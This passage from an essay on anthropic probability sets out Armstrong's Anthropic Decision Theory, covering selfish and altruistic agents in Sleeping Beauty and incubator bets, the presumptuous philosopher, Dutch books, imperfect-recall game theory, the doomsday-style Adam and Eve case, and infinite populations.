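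and she pays up to £1/2. The whole difference comes from the middle row. The thirder-selfish weights are also those of Manfred's example with the second coin, in which a quarter of the probability went to a world with nobody in it.

Armstrong thought it pointless to argue about which of these agents is really selfish. In everyday life each of us has one body and one future, so the two utility functions agree. They differ only over copies and over people the machine might have made instead, where ordinary selfishness gives no guidance. He compared the halfer-selfish view to the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely. A halfer-selfish agent would happily step into a teleporter that builds a copy at the destination and destroys the original, while a thirder-selfish agent might refuse.

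One reader objected that people who agree that sparrows and crows are birds may disagree when they first see a penguin, but this does not make both answers equally good. The objection is fair, since a theory of personal identity might yet show that one kind of selfishness makes better sense than the other. But Armstrong needs only the weaker claim that both kinds are consistent. If they are, calling an agent "selfish" is not enough to determine the price.

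The distinction also explains why Anti-Beauty seemed to support £1/2. Armstrong had assumed that the person in the heads world was always Anti-Beauty herself. If we follow lackofcheese and allow that this person might instead be the copy she hates, whose losses she would enjoy, her own possible loss on heads balances the copy's. The two gains on tails cancel as before, so she is indifferent at every price. Mixing her values equally with a total utilitarian's now gives £2/3.

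Dai's ticket no longer causes trouble either. For a ticket that pays on heads, a thirder-selfish agent will pay £1/3 before she learns her room and £1/2 once she knows it is Room 1. A halfer-selfish agent will pay £1/2 before and £2/3 after. The first agent follows SIA's probabilities throughout and the second follows SSA's, so the bookmaker can't exploit a switch between them. In the case of the 100 people from the street, the two agents agree because everyone exists however the coin falls, and both will pay 99 cents.

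Another description of a selfish agent, from lackofcheese, leads it to trade at a certain loss. This agent values only its own happiness, and when it cannot tell which person it is, it averages over all the people it might be. The two possible people are Jack and Roger. Before it learns its name, the agent counts buying a coupon at price x as a full loss of x on heads and an average gain of 1 − x on tails, so it will pay up to £1/2. If it then learns that it is Jack, it stops caring about the heads world that contains only Roger. That leaves a 1/4 chance of losing x and a 1/2 chance of gaining 1 − x, so it will now pay up to £2/3. The same happens if it learns that it is Roger, so it would sell a coupon for 55p before learning its name and buy it back for 65p afterwards.

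Armstrong replied that these values do not amount to a utility function over worlds, which would value an even chance of two worlds at the average of their values. An agent that knows it is Jack values the heads world with Jack at −x and the heads world with Roger at 0, so an even chance of the two should be worth −x/2. Before it learns its name, however, the agent values that same chance at −x. It would be thirder-selfish if it used −x/2 throughout and halfer-selfish if it used −x throughout.

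lackofcheese pointed out that SSA, too, sticks to 1/2 while leaving out worlds in which you don't exist. Armstrong was quite willing to conclude that SSA was incoherent as well.

### The presumptuous philosopher places a bet

The two kinds of selfishness differ most sharply in Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories that they consider equally likely. The universe contains a trillion observers under one theory and a trillion trillion under the other. The physicists are about to run an experiment to find out which is right when a philosopher tells them they don't need to. By SIA, the larger universe is a trillion times more probable, and she will bet on it at those odds.

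SIA supports her only if the larger universe also contains more people in her position. If each universe contained one such philosopher, SIA would treat the theories as equally likely. Suppose there is one copy of her in the small universe and N in the large one, and each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is large.

An altruistic philosopher who adds up everyone's winnings is in the same position as a total utilitarian whose incubator makes N people on tails, so her coupon price is N/(N + 1). If N is a trillion, she will risk almost the whole pound, although she still thinks the theories equally likely. Armstrong writes in a later post, *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, that a win in the larger universe is worth a trillion times as much. He finds this no stranger than any other case where maximising expected utility means staking a lot on a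 small chance of an enormous gain.

An ordinary experiment would not change her mind either. Suppose the physicists' result is a million times more likely if the universe is small. The possible winnings still outweigh that evidence by a million to one, so she will keep betting on the large universe at any price up to about 99.9999p. She looks just as stubborn as the original philosopher, although she accepts the experiment's effect on the odds. People who are sure this bet is foolish may be picturing someone who bets for her own benefit. Armstrong suspects that we tend to imagine the philosopher as selfish and Beauty as selfless, which would help to explain why SIA seems absurd in the philosopher's story and sensible in Beauty's.

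The altruist does not gain from bets that selfish philosophers make, so she should leave those bets out of the sum. Altruistic and selfish philosophers want different things, so no linking between their decisions would be self-confirming.

Armstrong says that the selfish philosopher bets at even odds. In the large universe, all her copies win when she does, but she wants only her own pound. This is right if she is halfer-selfish, because she then values the lone philosopher in the small universe as herself and so pays £1/2, as she would in the incubator.

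A thirder-selfish philosopher will do something quite different. Take any one of the N people who would exist in the large universe. If the small universe contains just one of them, and each is equally likely to be the one, her chance of existing there is only 1/N. She is indifferent to what happens there otherwise, so she breaks even when

1/2 × 1/N × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 0,

which again gives N/(N + 1). She bets exactly as SIA recommends, and exactly like the altruist. Beluga had noticed in 2014 that selfish agents who pay £2/3 in the incubator must also accept these extreme odds, but did not think it a strong objection. Armstrong's 2017 revision separates the two kinds of selfishness in the incubator and still gives even odds for the selfish philosopher without saying which kind she is.

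Armstrong's defence of the altruist does not help her thirder-selfish colleague, who can win only one pound however many copies she has. The colleague accepts such long odds because, in the small universe, the person who loses the bet will almost certainly be someone else. That is a strange reason for someone who already exists and is holding the money, because if the universe is small, the loss will be hers. She can hardly dismiss that risk unless she takes her existence as evidence that the universe is large, as she should under SIA.

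## Is there still a fact about what one should believe?

Armstrong concluded from his examples that once an agent's preferences and its links with other agents have fixed a price, a disputed probability serves no further purpose. The 2011 text of *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* treats anthropic probabilities as tools with no objective meaning. Armstrong writes there that if a halfer and a thirder agree on every decision, their numbers are only slogans.

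### Counting guesses and placing bets

Repeated trials favour 1/3 if we count wakings and 1/2 if we count experiments. With a biased coin, the two ways of counting can lead to opposite guesses. In Armstrong's example, the coin has a 4/7 chance of landing heads, so 700 runs produce about 400 heads and 300 tails. If Beauty always guesses tails, she makes 600 correct guesses and 400 wrong ones, but she is right in only 300 of the 700 runs.

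Which count matters depends on the prize. If every correct guess earns her a pound, she should guess tails. If a correct guess means that the researchers will let her go home afterwards, she should guess heads, because being right twice is no better than being right once. (A second waking doesn't give her a second chance either, since she will guess the same again.)

Some thirders rely instead on a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable when offered but together lose money whatever happens. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock published one against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins £15 on tails and loses £15 on heads. At each waking, she accepts another bet that a halfer considers fair, winning £10 on heads and losing £10 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10, and if it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice, so she ends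 up £5 poorer either way.

R. A. Briggs, building on an idea of Frank Arntzenius, pointed out that this works only against a halfer who reasons causally. An evidential halfer sees that accepting the second bet would cost her £20 if the coin lands tails, so she refuses it. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses this reply to defend the halfer position, arguing that causal decision theory is the wrong theory for the problem.

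Armstrong objects that such betting arguments assume something about how copies value each other. The sure loss appears only if we add Tuesday's loss to Monday's. Someone who averages over the two wakings counts a gain of £5 on tails and a loss of £5 on heads, which is an ordinary gamble. Adding the losses is natural when both come out of one woman's bank account, but it is much less obviously right when they fall on two selfish strangers in the incubator.

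### Can a price reveal a probability?

Suppose a non-indexical agent gives tails a probability of p and counts n coupons if the coin lands tails. At a price of £x, it expects to gain pn(1 − x) − (1 − p)x, so its coupon price is

pn / (pn + 1 − p).

This formula gives the four prices found earlier when we use the halfer's or the thirder's probability and count one coupon or two. A halfer who counts both coupons and a thirder who counts one both pay £2/3, so someone who watches Beauty pay that price can't tell which she is. One reader replied that we can never infer a probability from behaviour alone, since we also need to know what the person wants. Armstrong agreed, but thought that with enough observation and a few assumptions we can normally separate beliefs from wants. He said that in anthropic problems we generally can't separate the probability from the agent's view of how much its own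 decision controls.

In his 2011 text, Armstrong makes the same point with a vote. A policy goes ahead only if all the identical copies vote for it, and each copy can take credit for the whole result or for an equal share. SIA multiplies the weight of a world with n copies by n, and taking a 1/n share of the credit cancels that factor. A thirder who takes a share should therefore always decide like a halfer who takes full credit.

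In the 2014 discussion of selfish agents, lackofcheese tested this claim with a thought experiment in which two coins are tossed. If both land heads, one person is created in each of Rooms 1, 2 and 3. Otherwise only one person is created, in Room 1 after heads then tails, Room 2 after tails then heads, or Room 3 after two tails. Each room has a true sign reading "This is not Room X", where X is one of the other two rooms, chosen at random. Each person picks coupon A or coupon B, and the coupons pay a charity only if everyone picks the same one. Coupon A pays $12 after two heads and nothing otherwise. Coupon B pays $6 after two heads and $2.40 otherwise.

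Under SIA, the probability of two heads is 1/2, because that outcome produces three of the six equally weighted possible people. Armstrong and lackofcheese disagreed about the probability under SSA.

| | Probability of two heads | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, one-third of the credit | 1/2 | $2.00 | $2.20 |
| SSA, full credit (lackofcheese) | 1/3 | $4.00 | $3.60 |
| SSA, full credit (Armstrong) | 1/4 | $3.00 | $3.30 |

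Armstrong started with all the possible occupants, assigning a probability of 1/12 to each of the three people in the two-heads world and 1/4 to each lone occupant. A sign rules out one of the three and one of the lone occupants, leaving odds of 2/12 to 2/4, or one to three, for the two-heads world. lackofcheese pointed out that the occupants learn about the experiment only after they come into existence, so they could just as well leave the excluded people out of the reference class from the start. Three equally likely worlds then remain, and the halfer picks A while the thirder picks B.

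Armstrong conceded that SSA's answer depends on the order in which one learns the information. He called this the old reference class problem, and said it was why he had favoured SIA when he still thought anthropic probabilities were meaningful. He suggested that a narrower reference class would also change the share of the credit. If the thirder takes half instead of a third, A is worth $3.00 and B $2.70, so the two agree again. But three people take part in the decision, and lackofcheese saw no reason to divide the credit by two except to make the answers match.

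lackofcheese also cited an older puzzle by a forum user called Psy-Kosh, in which nobody is copied. Ten people sit in separate rooms. A coin toss makes nine of them deciders on tails and one on heads. If the deciders all say yes, a charity receives $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads; if they all say no, it receives $700 either way. The best plan beforehand is to say no, because yes is worth only $550 on average.

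All ten people exist however the coin lands, so someone who learns that she is a decider assigns tails a probability of 9/10 under SIA, and also under SSA if the reference class contains all ten. If she takes full credit for the outcome, yes is worth $910, which is more than no. If she takes only a ninth of the credit when the coin lands tails, yes is worth $110 and no is worth $140. Here a halfer who takes full credit and a thirder who takes a share of the credit choose differently, even though they agree on the probability of tails.

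These halfers and thirders do choose differently in some cases, so their probabilities are not quite empty, but that doesn't make the probabilities good guides to action. ADT picks B in the first example and answers no in the second, using only the coins' ordinary odds. It needs no separately chosen reference class, since the people who count are those whose decisions are linked.

### Results from game theory

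Game theorists say that a player has imperfect recall if she forgets her earlier moves or something she once knew, as Beauty does. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer examines whether good decisions can tell us what to believe about our own place in the world. In one example, Beauty chooses Left or Right at each waking. Left pays 5 each time if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 each time if it landed tails. Judged on Sunday, always choosing Left is worth 2.5 on average and always choosing Right is worth 2. An evidential thirder compares 1/3 × 5 with 2/3 × 2 × 2 and chooses Right, because she counts the second tails waking twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff.

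Evidential halfers can also miss the best plan. Conitzer gives a case where Left is worth 2 and Right is worth 4/3. One set-up that produces these figures has two worlds. The first, with probability 2/3, contains one waking in a red room and one in a green room. The second, with probability 1/3, contains two wakings in red rooms. At each waking in a red room, the agent chooses between Left, which pays 3 only in the first world, and Right, which pays 2 only in the second. A halfer in a red room thinks the two worlds equally likely, because only half the wakings in the first are red. Counting both choices in the second world, she values Left at 1.5 and Right at 2, so she picks Right.

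A causal thirder gets both cases right, as she did with the coupon. Her choices match the Sunday plan exactly as long as the payoff at each waking depends only on what she does then.

Planning is harder when several choices combine to produce one result. An absent-minded driver must leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, but he can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. If he always leaves, or always continues, he never gets home. If he continues with probability c at each exit, he gets home with probability c(1 − c), which is highest at 1/4 when c is 1/2.

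His beliefs about where he is also depend on his plan. If he plans to leave at every exit, he can only be at the first. Under the best plan, he reaches the second exit half as often as the first, so a thirder's rule gives the first a probability of 2/3. Leaving now gets him home with probability 1/3. Continuing gets him home with probability 2/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/3, so he has no reason to change his plan.

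This agreement is an instance of a general result. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves that a causal thirder would not deviate from a plan exactly when the plan is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point of the planner's problem. Such points are the plans that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum, meaning that no slight change would bring an immediate improvement. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that every game of this kind has at least one stable plan for causal reasoners.

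The best plan always passes the test, but a worse one may pass too. Suppose Beauty will wake twice for certain and earns £10 if she presses red both times, £4 if she presses blue both times and nothing if she mixes them. If she plans to press blue, switching to red at just one waking would lose her the £4. A causal thirder can therefore stick with blue, while an agent using ADT chooses red.

The 2023 paper also pairs evidential reasoning with a form of double halving, the view that Beauty should keep her credence in heads at 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday. The best plan is stable for this pairing too. The same plan can therefore suit people who disagree about the probability of heads, so we can't infer from its success which of them is right.

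Some writers also deny that Beauty must stick to her Sunday plan. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends using evidential decision theory while also updating on one's existence by SIA, or by SSA with a broad reference class. With SIA, Beauty would pay up to 80p for the coupon, although on Sunday she would want to prevent this.

### What Beauty expects to see

Philosophers still discuss the puzzle in its original form, which is about a probability and does not mention money. *Too clever by halving* (Button, Rothschild and Spectre 2024) offers two arguments against the halfer's answer. Someone who thinks that Beauty's confidence is either justified or unjustified will not be satisfied by learning what she should pay for a coupon.

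Manfred, who had found the fault in Armstrong's third principle, made this objection repeatedly. Manfred held that probabilities encode a person's information about events and describe what she actually expects to see when she looks outside. Beauty can go online to find out whether it is Monday. If that is a meaningful event, she can be more or less confident of it beforehand, whether or not anything depends on it.

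Another reader suggested deciding that a penny is 99 per cent likely to land heads and spending a day betting accordingly. The losses, the reader argued, would show that what one observes is a different matter from how one makes decisions. Armstrong answered that the fault lay in the starting belief, and that a less dogmatic bettor would learn from the losses. For ordinary events, he said, a good scoring rule recovers the probability from a person's choices. The rule fails when people are duplicated, because nobody has said whether to add up the duplicates' scores or average them.

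Bostrom's story of Adam and Eve shows how much betting and expectation can differ. The first two humans know that they will have trillions of trillions of descendants if Eve becomes pregnant. Under SSA, it would then be extremely improbable for them to be the first two, so they should be almost certain that she won't. Bostrom has them firmly resolve to have sex unless an edible animal wanders into their cave, and they then confidently expect one to appear.

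Armstrong's 2011 text replaces this with a choice between two coupons that each pay Adam and Eve £1, the first if they have no descendants and the second if they have 10²⁴. The chance of pregnancy is 1/2, and everyone is selfish. If Adam and Eve choose without a prior commitment, they value the coupons equally. The result changes if everyone begins life as a rational baby who doesn't yet know who it is and can commit itself to a choice. In the world with 10²⁴ descendants, a baby has only 2 chances in 2 + 10²⁴ of being Adam or Eve, so it commits itself to valuing the first coupon about 5 × 10²³ times as highly as the second. Adam may keep to that commitment without expecting an animal to appear, whereas a believer in SSA does expect one, even if the two of them bet identically.

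The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who prefers SIA to SSA, accepts updateless choice as an option but suggests "not throwing out the concept of epistemology along the way". He largely sets betting arguments aside, partly because they quickly become complicated and he doesn't think they are the only test of an anthropic theory. A LessWrong contributor thought it troubling but not fatal for a belief to make no difference to any conceivable decision. The same contributor doubted that our intuitions about decisions are more reliable than what we know about probability.

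Armstrong wonders whether expectation makes sense for copies. Suppose ten copies of him are about to wake, and nine will see one thing while the tenth sees another. He might put the chance of seeing the rarer thing at 10 per cent, or at 50 per cent if he regards identical copies as a single person. Merging makes the problem harder, because it is unclear whether either of two identical copies about to become one has a 50 per cent chance of dying. With enough copying and merging, the probability of seeing something can differ from the probability of later remembering it.

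Manfred admitted that some questions about the number of copies may have no definite answer. A mind running on thick wires could split down the middle into two minds running on thinner wires, and whether it had been two people all along might only be a question of how we use words. Manfred still thought that a person's view of what counts as a copy was part of how she saw the world, and that she couldn't adjust it to suit herself. lackofcheese added that our confusion about anticipation doesn't prove that anticipation is meaningless, since a correct theory of personal identity might settle these cases.

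The writer Brian Tomasik came to agree with Armstrong. In *anthropics without reference classes*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, he had concluded that a proper account of anthropics seemed out of reach. In February 2015 he added an ending in which he calls most of the earlier reasoning partly confused. He now thinks of himself as all his copies at once, which lets him rely on non-anthropic probabilities. This removes the question of which copy he is while the copies remain identical, but it is less help to a copy who is about to open her door and wonders what number she will find on it.

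### Several questions instead of one

Armstrong later withdrew his claim that anthropic probabilities have no answer. In *Anthropic probabilities*, and more fully in his 2021 tunnel essay, he argues that the competing rules give correct answers to different questions about proportions.

Suppose a machine repeatedly creates universes, half of them small with one copy of you and half large with N copies. Each copy then watches a series of random bits. SIA gives the proportion of your copies who are in large universes, which is N/(N + 1). SSA gives the proportion of universes containing a copy of you that are large, which is 1/2. Full non-indexical conditioning, the method of *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives the proportion of large universes among those that contain someone with exactly your experiences.

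If N is 2, the third proportion is 1/2 before anyone sees a bit. Someone sees a 1 as their first bit in half the small universes and three-quarters of the large ones, so the proportion rises to 3/5 for a person who sees a 1. It also rises to 3/5 for a person who sees a 0, so you would know before looking that your probability was about to go up. The proportion approaches 2/3 as the bits accumulate.

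The other questions have drawbacks too. SSA's answer depends on who counts as a version of you. SIA's answer changes whenever the number of copies of you is due to change by different amounts in different possible worlds, which is why Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads goes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking.

In ordinary situations, these methods give the same answer. Suppose a tunnel contains 99 cars in the right lane and one in the left. A driver who can't see her lane has a 1/100 chance of being in the left one, whether we count drivers across all such tunnels or average the proportions tunnel by tunnel. The methods give different answers only when the number of people depends on the thing we are uncertain about. ADT addresses the further question of what it is best to do, given what I know about the observers, how we all decide and what I want.

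Two different proportions can both be correct. Suppose an investor repeatedly stakes all her coins, with a 90 per cent chance of multiplying them by ten and a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. If she wins at least once before she loses, nine-tenths of the coins she loses will be ones she has staked only once, even though each stake had only a 10 per cent chance of failing.

Armstrong applies the same idea to a theory by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, which says that humans evolved so early in the universe's history because fast-expanding aliens would leave no free planets for later species. Hanson argued that we should favour theories that make our early arrival less surprising, and Armstrong took this to include favouring SSA over SIA. He called that a category error, because the two assumptions answer different questions, and finding one answer surprising is no reason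 to switch questions. People planning an interstellar mission would want to know how often civilisations like ours meet such aliens, which is closer to SIA's question than to SSA's.

This works well when someone's purpose determines which question to ask, but less well when they only want to know how the coin fell. One reader told Armstrong that he did not care about his copies' scores and just wanted to be right himself. A reader of *Anthropic probabilities* thought that someone clever enough could settle the matter by checking their own memories.

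Suppose that every night someone tosses a separate coin for each living copy of you, duplicates that copy if the coin lands tails, and announces the result in the morning. After many nights, most of the people alive remember about two tails for every head. But if we start with the original person and follow one successor at random after each duplication, we usually reach someone who remembers about as many heads as tails. Both kinds of people exist in the same world. To know what to expect tomorrow, you would have to decide whether to think of yourself as someone picked at random from everyone alive or as the person reached by following random successors.

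Armstrong's list of questions removes the contradiction between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, since a halfer and a thirder can each be right about a different proportion. They can still disagree about which proportion, if any, should determine a person's confidence, and that is very nearly the original disagreement.

### Infinitely many observers

Carlsmith especially dislikes the way SIA breaks down in infinite cases. SIA can fail even when every possible universe is finite. Suppose the universe contains 2 observers with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. SIA multiplies each probability by the number of observers, so every size gets a weight of 1. Infinitely many equal weights can't be scaled to add up to 1, so SIA gives no probabilities in this case.

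Armstrong claims that ADT can work even with infinitely many observers, because it doesn't change the original probabilities, which already add up to 1. But the formula also requires the agent's values to give each act a definite expected value. Suppose that in the example above, every observer gains £1 if they all choose a certain option. A total utilitarian multiplies each probability by the number of gains and gets the same endless series of ones that made SIA fail. An average utilitarian counts £1 in every universe, so she expects to gain £1.

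If a single universe contains infinitely many people, even an average utilitarian needs an extra rule, because the average over an infinite population can depend on the order in which she counts people. A total utilitarian could keep her sums finite by capping the value of any outcome, but she would then see no value in helping anyone else in a world that had reached the cap.
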